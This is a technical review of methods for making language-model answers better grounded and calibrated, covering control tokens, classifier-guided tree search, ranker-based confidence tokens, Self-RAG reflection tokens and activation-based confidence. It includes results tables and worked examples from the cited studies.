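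Training on cleaner data did better than using control tokens in a later human evaluation. For *FaithDial* (2022), crowdworkers rewrote most of the wizards' replies in a set of Wizard of Wikipedia conversations so that the evidence supported them. The table gives results for T5, with cooperativeness rated from 1 to 4.

| Training data | Unsupported replies, without / with tokens | Cooperativeness, without / with tokens |
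|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 55.8% / 44.2% | 2.97 / 1.97 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% / 20.8% | 3.63 / 2.55 |

Rewriting the data removed more unsupported content than the tokens did, and it also made the replies more cooperative. Adding the tokens to the rewritten data prevented only about five more unsupported replies in 200 and still made the replies much less cooperative. However, rewriting more than 21,000 replies is expensive, whereas a program can assign the tokens.

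### Errors that remained

Some replies were still wrong with the tokens. In one test conversation, a user asked whether George Foreman invented the grill named after him. The evidence says that Michael Boehm of Batavia, Illinois, created the concept. GPT-2 with the tokens answered "yes, he created it by michael boehm of batavia". The reply avoids the first person and takes many of its words from the evidence, but it begins with the wrong answer. Adding resampling did not fix it, although resampling without the tokens produced a correct "no". T5 also made mistakes. When asked which countries have a version of "Dancing with the Stars", it listed Japan, which the evidence never mentioned.

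The Foreman question requires the inference that if Boehm created the concept, Foreman did not. Such questions are common in question answering, and a label can't supply the missing reasoning step. A label can make an answer more probable only if the model already gives that answer some probability, as in the calculation that started from 0.02.

The test conditions were also favourable, because a person had already selected the right evidence for each reply. The experiments therefore did not test how the models respond to missing, irrelevant or contradictory passages. The task was conversation, where a supported remark on a related subject can pass as a reasonable reply, whereas in question answering it would leave the user without an answer. These experiments are good evidence that tokens can change a model's style and reduce invention when the right text is in the prompt, but weak evidence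 about what happens after a failed search.

### Steering with a classifier during generation

An operator can also apply Bayes' rule without retraining the language model. A separate classifier estimates P(label | answer), and the program multiplies this by the language model's own probability at every step:

score of next token = P(token | text so far) × f(text so far + token, evidence)

Here f is the classifier's estimated probability that the finished answer will be supported. Suppose a model is giving Harrison's age, with a probability of 0.6 for "27" and 0.3 for "25", and the classifier returns 0.1 for "27" and 0.9 for "25". The scores are 0.06 and 0.27, so the program writes "25".

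The classifier's task is difficult because it has to judge unfinished text. Some earlier methods trained it on answers cut off at a random point and gave each fragment the complete answer's label. A fragment with no errors could then get a bad label because of an error later in the answer. Choi and colleagues instead label each token 1 until the first unsupported token, and 0 from there on. If "Manchester" were the first unsupported token in "Harrison was 25 and came from Manchester", every token before it would get a 1.

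To create such examples with little effort, they cut a real reply at a random point and have a language model continue it from an unrelated piece of evidence, with settings that encourage unlikely words. Each token in the continuation gets a zero. In other examples, they keep the whole reply but swap its evidence for an unrelated text, and every token gets a zero.

Picking the best token at each step can still lead into a dead end, so their method, KCTS, looks ahead with a tree search. It explores possible continuations and at each branch follows the token with the highest value of

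average estimated support + c × P(token) × √(visits to the branch) ÷ (1 + visits to the token)

The first term favours continuations that have looked well supported so far. The second favours tokens that are probable under the language model but that the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. When the search reaches the end of an explored path, it adds the most probable next tokens, scores the partial text with the classifier and updates the averages along the path. After a fixed number of rounds, the program writes the token it visited most often and repeats the search for the next one.

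Choi and colleagues tested KCTS with a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model on Wizard of Wikipedia topics that were absent from the training data. An automatic evaluator scored how well the evidence supported the replies, and three people rated 100 examples on a scale of 1 to 3. FUDGE is an earlier method that uses a classifier without KCTS's tree search.

| | Automatic support score | Human rating of support | Human rating of relevance |
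|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 75.7 | 1.95 | 2.30 |
| Flan-T5 with FUDGE | 83.5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| Flan-T5 with KCTS | 91.8 | 2.37 | 2.55 |
| Flan-T5 fine-tuned on the task | 95.2 | not rated | not rated |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 96.2 | 2.62 | 2.73 |

Relevance improved along with support, unlike in the experiments with tokens. The raters considered 17% of the KCTS replies unnatural copies of the evidence, compared with 12% for plain Flan-T5 and 21% for FUDGE. However, two of the three raters had helped develop the method, and the evidence was again the passage that a person had selected.

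Fine-tuning the same model gave a higher automatic score than KCTS, so the tree search is most useful to operators who can't retrain a model or don't want to risk damaging its other abilities. The search is also slow, because every round runs both the language model and the classifier. Guiding only the first five tokens of a reply takes less computation and still raised the automatic score to 85.9, more than 60% of the full gain, which suggests that a well-supported beginning helps keep the rest of the reply well supported.

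Daheim and colleagues apply Bayes' rule in another way. They prefer replies from which a second model could reconstruct the evidence:

P(reply | evidence, conversation) ∝ P(evidence | reply, conversation) × P(reply | conversation)

The first factor rewards using the evidence, and the second rewards a natural response to the previous remark. An operator can change the weights to favor one over the other, and a high weight on the first leads to more copying. The method improved factual consistency less than the control tokens did on most datasets, but its replies seemed better connected to the conversation. Using the method and the control tokens together usually gave the most consistent replies. Searching for such replies can take up to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation.

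They also tested this method with documents from a real retriever, which found the right document 87.2% of the time. Consistency with the retrieved document rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. This test did not include the control tokens.

### Newer models

*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a related cue for the more recent models Vicuna and Llama 3. Even when these models answered from memory, one of their attention heads often still focused on the answer in the passage. The method finds the words this head attends to and adds them to the prompt as a hint. This made answers more faithful to the passage than did ordinary prompting or context-aware decoding, which amplifies the passage's effect on the token probabilities. The result doesn't show whether a token for "supported" would help these models, because the hint points to words in the passage, whereas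 a control token specifies a property of the answer.

GPT-2, T5 and BART needed special training to learn what a control token meant. Current models already follow written instructions to answer only from supplied documents, and these instructions serve much the same purpose. A token might still be more reliable than an instruction, because the model learns its meaning from thousands of scored examples. But tokens helped only slightly in *FaithDial* after the data had been cleaned, which suggests that they add little to a model that has already learned to stay close to its evidence.

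## Confidence tokens on candidate passages and on the answer

The control tokens for Wizard of Wikipedia described only the reply. A developer can also label the pieces of evidence, or train the model to write a label before it answers. A research group at Amazon Alexa tried both in 2022, using labels based on an answer ranker's scores.

### From choosing a sentence to writing one

Voice assistants often answered by reading out the web sentence that a ranker scored highest, which could be correct but awkward. When the question was what year Isaac Newton died, one ranker's top sentence also gave his date of birth and called him a physicist and mathematician. In *Answer Generation for Retrieval-based Question Answering Systems*, Hsu, Lind and colleagues (2021) instead gave the ranker's top five sentences to a language model, which wrote "Isaac Newton died in 1727."

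Raters accepted up to 32 percentage points more of these written answers than of the ranker's choices. To be accepted, an answer had to be factually correct, sound natural and need no further information, so some of the gain came from better wording. Hsu and colleagues also noticed that T5 was more likely to hallucinate, while BART often copied its input. Tuning largely stopped T5 from hallucinating, but they couldn't get BART to copy less.

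On questions from a voice assistant, T5 beat the ranker by 19.9% after training on human-written answers, but by only 5.3% after training on good sentences from the web. Human-written answers are expensive because someone has to read the sources and compose each one. In *Knowledge Transfer from Answer Ranking to Answer Generation*, Gabburo, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to train without them.

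### Turning a ranking into training examples

The method starts with unlabelled questions and candidate sentences. A ranker gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1. The model learns to write the highest-scoring sentence as the answer, given the next five as input. The method also divides the scores into five equal ranges, each with its own token: NO for scores below 0.2, then DOUBT, MAYBE and PROBABLY, and YES for scores of 0.8 or more.

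The table applies this to the question about George Harrison's age, with invented sentences and scores.

| Rank | Candidate sentence | Score | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out. | 0.95 | YES |
| 2 | "Wonderwall Music", his first solo album, appeared in November 1968. | 0.84 | YES |
| 3 | Harrison's date of birth was 25 February 1943. | 0.55 | MAYBE |
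| 4 | Ringo Starr was 29 when his first solo album came out. | 0.38 | DOUBT |
| 5 | "All Things Must Pass" came out in 1970. | 0.31 | DOUBT |
| 6 | The Beatles recorded at Abbey Road. | 0.08 | NO |

The input consists of the question and sentences 2 to 6, each with its token in front. With a semicolon for the separator, it has the form

question ; YES sentence 2 ; MAYBE sentence 3 ; DOUBT sentence 4 ; DOUBT sentence 5 ; NO sentence 6

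and the target output is

YES sentence 1

Gabburo and colleagues tested the input tokens and the output token separately and together. They added the tokens to the model's vocabulary because ordinary words such as "Probably" and "Maybe" gave worse results.

The output token does two jobs, since the model writes it before the answer:

P(token, answer | input) = P(token | input) × P(answer | token, input)

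The first factor can serve as a confidence score. The second steers the answer, just as a control token in the input would.

A third use of the scores needs no tokens. Training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target's words. Loss weighting changes this to

weighted loss = (ranker's score for the target ÷ Z) × ordinary loss

where Z is a constant that normalizes the scores over the training set. A target with a score of 0.95 counts five times as much as one with 0.19. Loss weighting thus makes the model learn less from poor targets, while an output token lets it learn from them but keeps them apart from the good ones.

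### How much the tokens helped

The main test used MS MARCO, a collection of queries from the Bing search engine. Gabburo and colleagues trained a large T5 model on about 655,000 questions, then had five people judge each of its answers to 1,000 other questions.

| Training of the answering model | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| None (the ranker's top sentence is the answer) | 79.3% |
| Ranked sentences, without scores | 79.9% |
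| With loss weighting | 81.5% |
| With input tokens | 82.0% |
| With the output token | 82.5% |
| With both kinds of token and loss weighting | 83.7% |
| Answers written by people | 82.6% |
| Both kinds of token and loss weighting, then answers written by people | 85.3% |

The full method beat training on human answers by 1.1 points and the plain ranking by 3.8. Loss weighting alone gave 1.6 of those 3.8 points, so the tokens added 2.2. The difference between input and output tokens was five questions in 1,000, too few to say which kind works better.

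A second test used 50 million questions to the Alexa assistant and a smaller T5 model. The data are private, so the results are reported only as differences from the ranker. The plain method gained 1.34 points, loss weighting raised the gain to 4.08, and adding both kinds of token raised it to 7.35. The tokens helped by a few points in both tests. A copied sentence that did not answer the question would fail the measure used in these tests, but it could pass the one used for the Wizard of Wikipedia tokens.

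### Targets that the input lacks

The method always removes the target sentence from the input, so training can reward the model for writing things that its input doesn't contain. Hsu and colleagues did the same when they had no human answer to use, presumably because the model would otherwise learn to copy.

In the Harrison example this is harmless because sentences 2 and 3 together give his age. But if the search had missed his date of birth, the target would still contain 25, and the model could make that number more probable only by remembering it or guessing. Loss weighting doesn't prevent this. The ranker scores the target against the question, so a good answer gets a high weight even when the other five sentences contain none of its facts.

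How often this happens is unknown. Web pages repeat each other, so much of a target may also appear in the sentences ranked below it. In the published examples, the model also receives the top-ranked sentence when in use, so it has better evidence than it had in training. It tended to copy and condense the highest-scored sentences, which would be unexpected if it had mainly learned to invent.

The group's next system did produce an error of this kind. *Learning Answer Generation using Supervision from Automatic Question Answering Evaluators* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a question about the population of Albany, Minnesota. The input gave 2,662 people as a 2017 estimate, but the model attributed the number to the 2010 census, although the year 2010 appeared nowhere in its input. Web text about small towns often uses a stock phrase to cite census figures, so the model could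 have learned the phrase from targets that contained it, or in its original training.

The 2023 system also did not use the tokens. In its most accurate version on MS MARCO, the model writes several answers to each training question, an automatic evaluator scores them, and answers scoring at least 0.9 become additional training targets. Human-judged accuracy rose from 77.5% to 87.7%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 produced more examples, but accuracy was only 84.6%. Because the model composes these targets from the input, they should also contain fewer facts missing from the input. The 87.7% isn't comparable with the previous year's 83.7% because the ratings were separate, but strict selection of training answers again proved a serious alternative to labelling them.

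### Correct according to whom

The raters saw the question, the answer and, where one existed, a reference answer. They judged whether the answer was correct and did not check it against the input sentences. Therefore, none of the accuracy figures from 2022 measure whether the input sentences supported the answers.

One published case shows both problems. For the question of whether Saturn or Neptune is colder, the ranker's top four sentences were these:

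| Content of the sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Saturn averages −178 °C. | 0.98 |
| Neptune's upper atmosphere drops to −218 °C. | 0.90 |
| Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune have no real solid surfaces. | 0.79 |
| Jupiter is the fifth planet from the Sun and the largest. | 0.74 |

The model trained with tokens and loss weighting answered that Uranus is the fifth planet from the Sun and the largest. It had applied a fact about Jupiter to Uranus, and the fact was irrelevant to the question. The ranker may have contributed to the error, because it gave the Jupiter sentence a score of 0.74, which is in the PROBABLY range, even though the sentence isn't about temperature.

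The model trained on human answers wrote that Neptune is colder, as the two temperatures indicate. But the reference answer was "The planet Saturn is colder", and Gabburo and colleagues class both models' answers as incorrect. So the answer that the evidence supported and the answer that contradicted it received the same mark. (In another example the model with tokens did better. Its rival gave a nurse's starting salary as the average salary.)

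### The output token as a confidence score

To test whether the output token is related to correctness, Gabburo and colleagues grouped answers to questions from WikiQA, another set of Bing queries, by the token the model wrote first.

| Token | Ranker scores it stands for | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.8–1.0 | 78.6% |
| PROBABLY | 0.6–0.8 | 71.2% |
| MAYBE | 0.4–0.6 | 69.1% |
| DOUBT | 0.2–0.4 | 66.0% |
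| NO | 0.0–0.2 | 60.5% |

The tokens are in the right order, but their values are far off if read as probabilities. Answers after NO, which stands for a score below 0.2, were correct three times in five. The token predicts the ranker's score for a target sentence, and training does not tie it to whether the model's own answer is correct.

An operator could correct the values by reading NO as 60.5%, YES as 78.6%, and so on. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) warn in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* that even corrected scores can mislead someone who asks about only one subject. In their example, answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time overall, but 65% in one group of questions and 95% in another. They propose computing the correction separately for groups of similar questions and answers.

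Rejecting every answer that starts with NO is the obvious use of the token. What this achieves depends on how many answers start with each token, which Gabburo and colleagues do not report. If the five tokens were equally common, 100 questions would give these results:

| | Keep all answers | Reject NO | Keep only YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69.1 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Wrong answers | 30.9 | 23.0 | 4.3 |
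| Precision | 69.1% | 71.2% | 78.6% |
| Effective reliability | 38.2% | 34.0% | 11.4% |

Rejecting the answers labeled NO would remove about 8 wrong answers and 12 correct ones, and raise precision by 2 points. Under effective reliability, this improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the reward for a correct one. Even if an operator kept only the answers labeled YES, more than a fifth of them would be wrong.

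The real effect could be even smaller, because there may have been hardly any NO answers to reject. A model trained with both kinds of token and loss weighting got 78.7% of all WikiQA questions right. If the table describes the same model, nearly all its answers must have begun with YES, because a sizeable share of NO answers would have pulled its overall accuracy well below 78.6%.

The token may also give the operator little information beyond the ranker's scores. In training, the target always scores at least as high as every sentence in the input, so whenever the first input sentence is labeled YES, the output also starts with YES. A model can learn to copy that first label. Comparing the token with the ranker's top score would show whether the token adds anything. The ranker's score is also available before the model generates any text.

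### Forcing the model to start with a given token

The program can also write the first token itself and let the model continue. Gabburo and colleagues did this with a question about which city hosted a world's fair in 1900.

| Forced token | Answer |
|---|---|
| YES | "The 1900 world's fair was held in Paris, France." |
| PROBABLY | Almost the same sentence |
| MAYBE | A longer sentence about the importance of the Paris fair, with an opening date |
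| DOUBT | An ungrammatical sentence about an exhibition in Paris in 1902, with named artists and the number of their works |
| NO | A rambling sentence about some glass that someone shipped to Paris for the fair |

This is expected from the training data. Targets with low scores were web sentences that didn't answer the question, so NO leads the model to imitate such sentences rather than to be cautious. The DOUBT answer is more specific than the YES answer, and none of the five answers expresses doubt.

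The only evidence for forced decoding is this example, which Gabburo and colleagues call anecdotal. They don't give its input sentences, so readers can't tell whether the YES answer drew on them either, and they report no accuracy figures comparing forced YES with letting the model choose. Forcing YES would also discard the confidence signal unless the program first recorded the probability the model gave each token.

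### Tokens for how confident an answer sounds

A token can also control how a model expresses doubt. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) asked the 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot BlenderBot trivia questions without retrieved passages. It got 4.8% right but sounded confident in more than a quarter of its answers, and only 13.7% of those confident answers were correct.

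In their system, the chatbot first answers the question. A second model, the calibrator, then estimates from the chatbot's internal states how likely the answer is to be correct. The system uses this estimate to choose one of three tokens: one for admitting ignorance, one for sounding unsure and one for sounding confident. A retrained version of the chatbot then rewrites the answer to match the token. In practice, the system chose the confident token for estimates above 0.375 and the unsure token for all others.

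| 3,793 test questions | Original chatbot | With calibrator and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |
| Share of these that were correct | 13.7% | 38.9% |
| All answers that were correct | 4.8% | 5.1% |

The small change in overall accuracy is not statistically significant. In absolute numbers, confident wrong answers fell from about 917 to 44, but confident right answers also fell, from about 145 to 28. The system became more honest by sounding confident far less often. When asked what kind of animal a garron is, the original chatbot said a lizard, and the new one said it wasn't sure but thought it was a lizard. (A garron is a pony.)

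The rewriting sometimes changed the content of an answer. When asked how many von Trapp children there were in "The Sound of Music", the model gave a hedged "eight" with the unsure token. With the confident token, it also answered eight, but named Sally Field and Johnny Depp among the children. An instruction to sound certain can thus introduce new false details. About 88% of the originally correct answers stayed correct under the confident token.

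This design is more transparent than the Alexa group's because a separate calibrator trained on correctness picks the token. However, if the passages don't support "I think it's a lizard", the answer is still an unsupported claim, even though the hedge warns the reader.

### Confidence tokens after the answer

Self-REF moves the confidence token to the end, after the answer. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) first have a model answer a set of training questions. They add a "confident" token to each correct answer and an "unconfident" token to each wrong one, then train the model on the results. For wrong answers, they train it only on the token, so the model learns to recognize its errors without learning to repeat them. The Alexa group's method lacks this protection because it trains the model to write whatever sentence follows NO.

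The confidence score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities. Mulakkayala and colleagues calculate their support score the same way, using the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

Chuang and colleagues used the score to decide which questions a small Llama 3 model should send to one almost nine times its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, sending the 39% of questions with the lowest scores matched the large model's accuracy. When they used the probabilities of the answer tokens as the score instead, the small model had to send 90% of the questions, and when they used its stated confidence, it had to send all of them. They also tested the score for abstention by removing the right option from half of the questions. The score separated those questions from the intact ones better than four other confidence measures did.

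The advantage shrank on unfamiliar material. A model that had learned to use the tokens on OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, had to pass on 70% of the MMLU questions. Some tokens were also plainly wrong, such as a "confident" after a wrong count of processor cycles.

Later methods use finer scales. In *ConfTuner* (2025), the model writes a confidence token, a number from 0 to 100, after its answer. Training encourages the model to give the highest probability to the number that best matches how likely the answer is to be correct.

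The position of a confidence token determines what it can measure. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) have a model state its confidence once before it starts reasoning and again after it has answered. Suppose the model gets a question right in 12 of 16 attempts. The first number should be 0.75 in every attempt, because it estimates whether the model can solve the question. The second should be 1 after a correct answer and 0 after a wrong one. Training each number towards its own target cut calibration error on a set of mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single number. The Alexa group's token corresponds to the first number, and Self-REF's to the second.

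*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence stated before and after answering and found that the later statement was better calibrated in nearly all settings. The gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics, where problems can show up as the model works.

These methods concern correctness, and their tests supplied no retrieved passages. (Self-RAG also has tokens for support.) Passages make confidence harder to calibrate. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models three retrieved passages per question and asked them to state their confidence as a percentage. The average calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and retriever. In a controlled test with two of the models, adding two passages that contradicted the right one made the answers less reliable but left stated confidence about the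 same. Adding two irrelevant passages raised stated confidence.

Liu and colleagues improved calibration by training models on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges each passage before it answers. But under one of their rules, the model falls back on its own knowledge when the passages include a false one. The model can therefore give a high confidence score to an answer that the passages don't support.

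### Labels on passages in later systems

*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also labels the input, putting "high", "medium" or "low" credibility in front of each retrieved document. The label starts from the document's relevance, drops if the document is old, and can be no higher than the reliability of its source. The table shows the percentage of a Mistral model's outputs that contained the correct answer. In the news test, three-quarters of the articles were fake.

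| | HotpotQA | News with fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 28.8 | 20.4 |
| Documents reordered by relevance | 33.8 | 37.3 |
| Documents with labels, no special training | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| Documents with labels, after training to use them | 50.2 | 61.3 |

Without training, the labels helped this model less than changing the order of the documents did. The trained model used the labels well, but part of its gain may have come from also learning to reason about the documents, since its training answers included explanations that GPT-3.5 had written after being shown the correct answer. The news test also favored the labels, because the researchers had commissioned the fake articles and could label them all as unreliable. Keeping documents with low confidence labels worked better than discarding them, since some contained useful facts.

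An operator rarely knows which documents are false. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates credibility from agreement, scoring a document higher the closer its vector is to those of the other documents. It puts the resulting labels in the prompt, repeats this with several sets of scores, and chooses the answer that agrees best with the others. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.3% for one Mistral model, but on HotpotQA it fell from 26.6% to 22.6% for a Gemma model. Some of the gains may come from choosing among several answers rather than from the labels.

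Agreement between documents is also a poor guide when most of them share a mistake, as Adila and colleagues acknowledge. If three of five pages call "All Things Must Pass" Harrison's first solo album, the method would probably give those three higher confidence labels than the two that correctly name "Wonderwall Music".

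## Models that grade the support for their own answers

An answer ranker compares an answer with the question, so tokens based on its scores don't show whether the passages support the answer. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to grade this support itself and write the grade after each sentence. Their models were versions of Llama 2 and are now old, but later systems still build on the design or are compared with it.

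### Four kinds of reflection token

The model's vocabulary includes special "reflection tokens" of four kinds.

| Token | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether a search would help with the next sentence | Yes, no, continue with the earlier passage |
| Relevant | Whether a passage is useful for the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Supported | Whether the passage supports the sentence | Fully, partially, not at all |
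| Useful | Whether the response is helpful, true or not | 1 to 5 |

For the question about George Harrison's age, generation has four steps:

1. The model writes a "retrieve" token. If it is "yes", the retriever fetches several passages.
2. For each passage separately, the model writes a relevance token and then a candidate sentence.
3. It grades each candidate with a support token and a usefulness token.
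4. The program ranks the candidates, keeps the best and returns to step 1 for the next sentence. The passage behind each sentence becomes its citation.

An operator can also make searches more or less frequent by adjusting a threshold. The program then searches whenever P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no)) is above that threshold. Asai and colleagues set it at 0.2 for most tasks, so the program often searched even when the model gave "no" the higher probability.

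### How the model learned to write the tokens

Labelling every sentence by hand would have taken a long time, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label between about 3,800 and 19,300 examples for each kind of token. They used these examples to train a critic, a separate 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that predicts the labels.

The critic then labelled about 146,000 questions and instructions that already had answers. When an answer needed facts, a retriever looked for passages that matched it, and the critic judged each sentence against them. If a passage at least partly supported the sentence, the program inserted it. Otherwise, the program inserted a random passage from the results with its negative label.

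Finally, the answering model, or generator, learned to predict both the answers and the tokens. Training skipped the words of the passages, so the model did not learn to write those. The critic is not used after training, because the generator writes the tokens itself.

This procedure also trains the generator to write unsupported sentences and label them afterwards. More than 17,000 of the examples came from Wizard of Wikipedia, where most replies contain unsupported content. The support token comes after the sentence, so it can't change how the model writes that sentence, as a control token in front of the answer can. It can only help the program choose among finished candidates. If every candidate is poor, the program still has to pick one or discard them all.

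### Ranking the candidates

The program scores each candidate sentence by adding weighted token scores to the probability of the text:

score = P(sentence | question, passage, earlier text) + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × support + w₃ × usefulness

The relevance score is the probability of "relevant" divided by the sum for both relevance tokens. The support score gives half credit for partial support:

support = [P(fully) + 0.5 × P(partially)] ÷ [P(fully) + P(partially) + P(not at all)]

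The usefulness score is an average in which the five ratings count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The program keeps the two best partial answers after each sentence, in case the higher-scoring one continues badly.

Suppose two passages lead to these candidates, with invented numbers:

| | "Harrison was 25." | "Harrison was 25 when he released 'Wonderwall Music', the soundtrack to a film." |
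|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| P(fully), P(partially), P(not at all) | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 |
| Support | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Usefulness | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Score with support weight 1 | 2.20 | 2.25 |
| Score with support weight 2 | 3.10 | 2.90 |

The longer sentence scores higher with the default weights, but the shorter one scores higher once the weight on support exceeds 1.2. The remark about the film is true, but neither passage mentions it. A higher weight on support removes such additions whether they are true or false.

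The operator can change the weights without retraining the model. A stricter setting discards every sentence that the model labels as unsupported, even if the sentence scores well otherwise.

### Results of Self-RAG

The table compares Self-RAG with other systems that received retrieved passages. PopQA has questions about obscure subjects, TriviaQA has general trivia questions, and ASQA requires longer answers with citations. Citation precision measures whether the cited passages fully support the claims. All figures are percentages.

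| | PopQA, correct | TriviaQA, correct | ASQA, correct | ASQA, citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the same answers without tokens | 48.7 | 57.3 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 46.1 | 66.9 | 34.8 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT (2023) | 50.8 | 65.7 | 40.7 | 65.1 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 31.7 | 70.3 |

The smaller Self-RAG model scored 6 points higher on PopQA and 9 points higher on TriviaQA than the model trained on the same answers. ChatGPT did better still on TriviaQA, scoring 74.3% without any passages. On ASQA, Self-RAG's citation precision was 13 times that of the comparison model, but its answers were correct no more often. Citation precision differed partly because Self-RAG is designed to write each sentence from one passage and cite that passage, while the comparison model had no training with passages.

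Another result is better evidence that Self-RAG relied on its passages. Asai and colleagues took questions from PopQA and TriviaQA that each model had answered correctly and checked whether the answer appeared in the passages. It was missing in 2% of cases for Self-RAG, compared with 15% to 20% for three other models.

They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, using versions trained on 50,000 examples. Training without the critic's tokens, or without retrieved passages, lowered performance considerably on all three datasets. Using only the top-ranked passage caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA. Leaving the support score out of the ranking hurt results on ASQA, so the support token helps when the system writes an answer as well as during training.

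Raising the weight on support improved citation precision but lowered MAUVE, an automatic measure of fluency. Longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that their citations don't fully support. The smaller Self-RAG model scored higher than the larger one on the factual accuracy of biographies (81.2% against 80.2%). Asai and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter, precisely grounded text. Shorter answers can therefore account for some of the improvement in support.

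### How accurate the support tokens are

A support token can be wrong because GPT-4 mislabeled an example, the critic failed to reproduce GPT-4's label, or the generator failed to reproduce the critic's label.

Asai and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-4's support labels and agreed with 18 (90%). On examples held back from training, the critic matched GPT-4's support labels 93.5% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, GPT-4's label is right and the critic matches it in about 84% of cases. Because the sample was only 20 labels, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. The critic matched GPT-4 less often on relevance (80.2%) and usefulness (73.5%), where it often confused ratings of 4 and 5.

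These figures describe the critic's judgement of existing answers, but a user of Self-RAG depends on the generator's judgement of its own sentences. To check the generator's judgement, Asai and colleagues had people review 50 samples from PopQA and the biographies. The raters mostly agreed with the relevance and support tokens.

In one published example, the model wrote that someone had been a company's chief executive since 2010, although according to the passage this person stepped down in 2015. The model then correctly labelled its own sentence as contradictory. In another example, it listed song titles that weren't in the passage and labelled the sentence as partially supported.

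### Adding a confidence score for the answer phrase

The text probability in Self-RAG's ranking covers the whole sentence, so it depends on wording as well as on the answer. *ANSPRE* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) separates the two with an answer prefix. For the Harrison question, the model would first write "George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out was" and then complete the sentence once for each passage. The probability of the completion, "25", is the confidence score.

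For ranking, they combine this with a second probability:

ANSPRE score = w × P(answer | question, prefix, passage) + (1 − w) × P(prefix and answer, without the passage)

The second term measures how plausible the full statement is, judged from the model's memory alone. The program adds up the normalized scores of identical answers from different passages and chooses the answer with the highest total.

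The prefix mainly makes answers shorter. On TriviaQA, 48.3% of a Llama 2 model's ordinary responses contained the correct answer, but only 9.8% were exactly that answer. With the prefix, 52.9% contained the correct answer and 47.6% were exactly that answer.

Le and colleagues also combined the method with Self-RAG by adding a weighted ANSPRE score to the scores from the reflection tokens, and they report significantly better results than with Self-RAG alone. However, the combination can favour unsupported answers. If the model's training makes "27" a very likely answer, the memory term raises the score of a sentence with that age even when the support token lowers it.

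### Reading confidence from the model's activations

CtrlA uses no reflection tokens. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRLA*, look for confidence in a model's activations, the internal vectors that it computes for each token. (This is a different group from the one behind *NOVA*.) Their method finds one direction in each layer for honesty and another for confidence, and needs no retraining:

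1. They give the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once a dishonest one.
2. They subtract the second set of vectors from the first. The words of the statement are identical, so the difference should reflect the instruction.
3. They repeat this for many statements and take the direction along which the differences vary most. This is the honesty direction, v.

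They find the confidence direction in the same way, using "confident" and "unconfident" and statements that GPT-4 wrote for the purpose.

While the model generates text, the program adds a multiple of the honesty direction to each token's vector r:

new r = r + λv

Setting λ to 0.3 should make the model more willing to admit what it doesn't know. The program also computes a confidence score for each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector with the confidence direction, averaging it over the layers and rescaling it. If the score is below a threshold for any word that adds new information, the program searches for passages and has the model rewrite the sentence. In one example, the model writes that the physicist Eugene Parker was born in Chicago. The confidence score drops, and the model uses the retrieved passage to correct the birthplace to Houghton, Michigan.

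A separate rule detects phrases such as "I don't know". The confidence score would miss these cases because it can be high even when the response gives no answer.

In the main tests with a Mistral model, CtrlA answered 76.4% of TriviaQA questions and 61.8% of PopQA questions correctly, compared with 62.7% and 51.9% for a single search before answering. CtrlA also scored higher than Self-RAG, but Self-RAG was built on Llama 2, a weaker model than Mistral. In the next table, every row uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows exact matches and F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, on two sets of questions that require combining facts.

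| | 2WikiMultihopQA: exact / F1 | HotpotQA: exact / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 14.6 / 22.3 | 18.4 / 27.5 |
| One search | 16.9 / 25.5 | 16.4 / 25.0 |
| Self-RAG | 4.6 / 19.6 | 6.8 / 17.5 |
| CtrlA | 34.3 / 40.8 | 32.3 / 42.4 |

Liu and colleagues took the Self-RAG scores from earlier work instead of running the model. Wordy answers probably explain part of Self-RAG's low exact-match scores, as with the Llama 2 model in the *ANSPRE* tests. But Self-RAG also had a lower F1 score than even a model that had no passages. One likely reason is that it writes and grades each sentence against a single passage, so a claim that combines facts from two passages can look unsupported.

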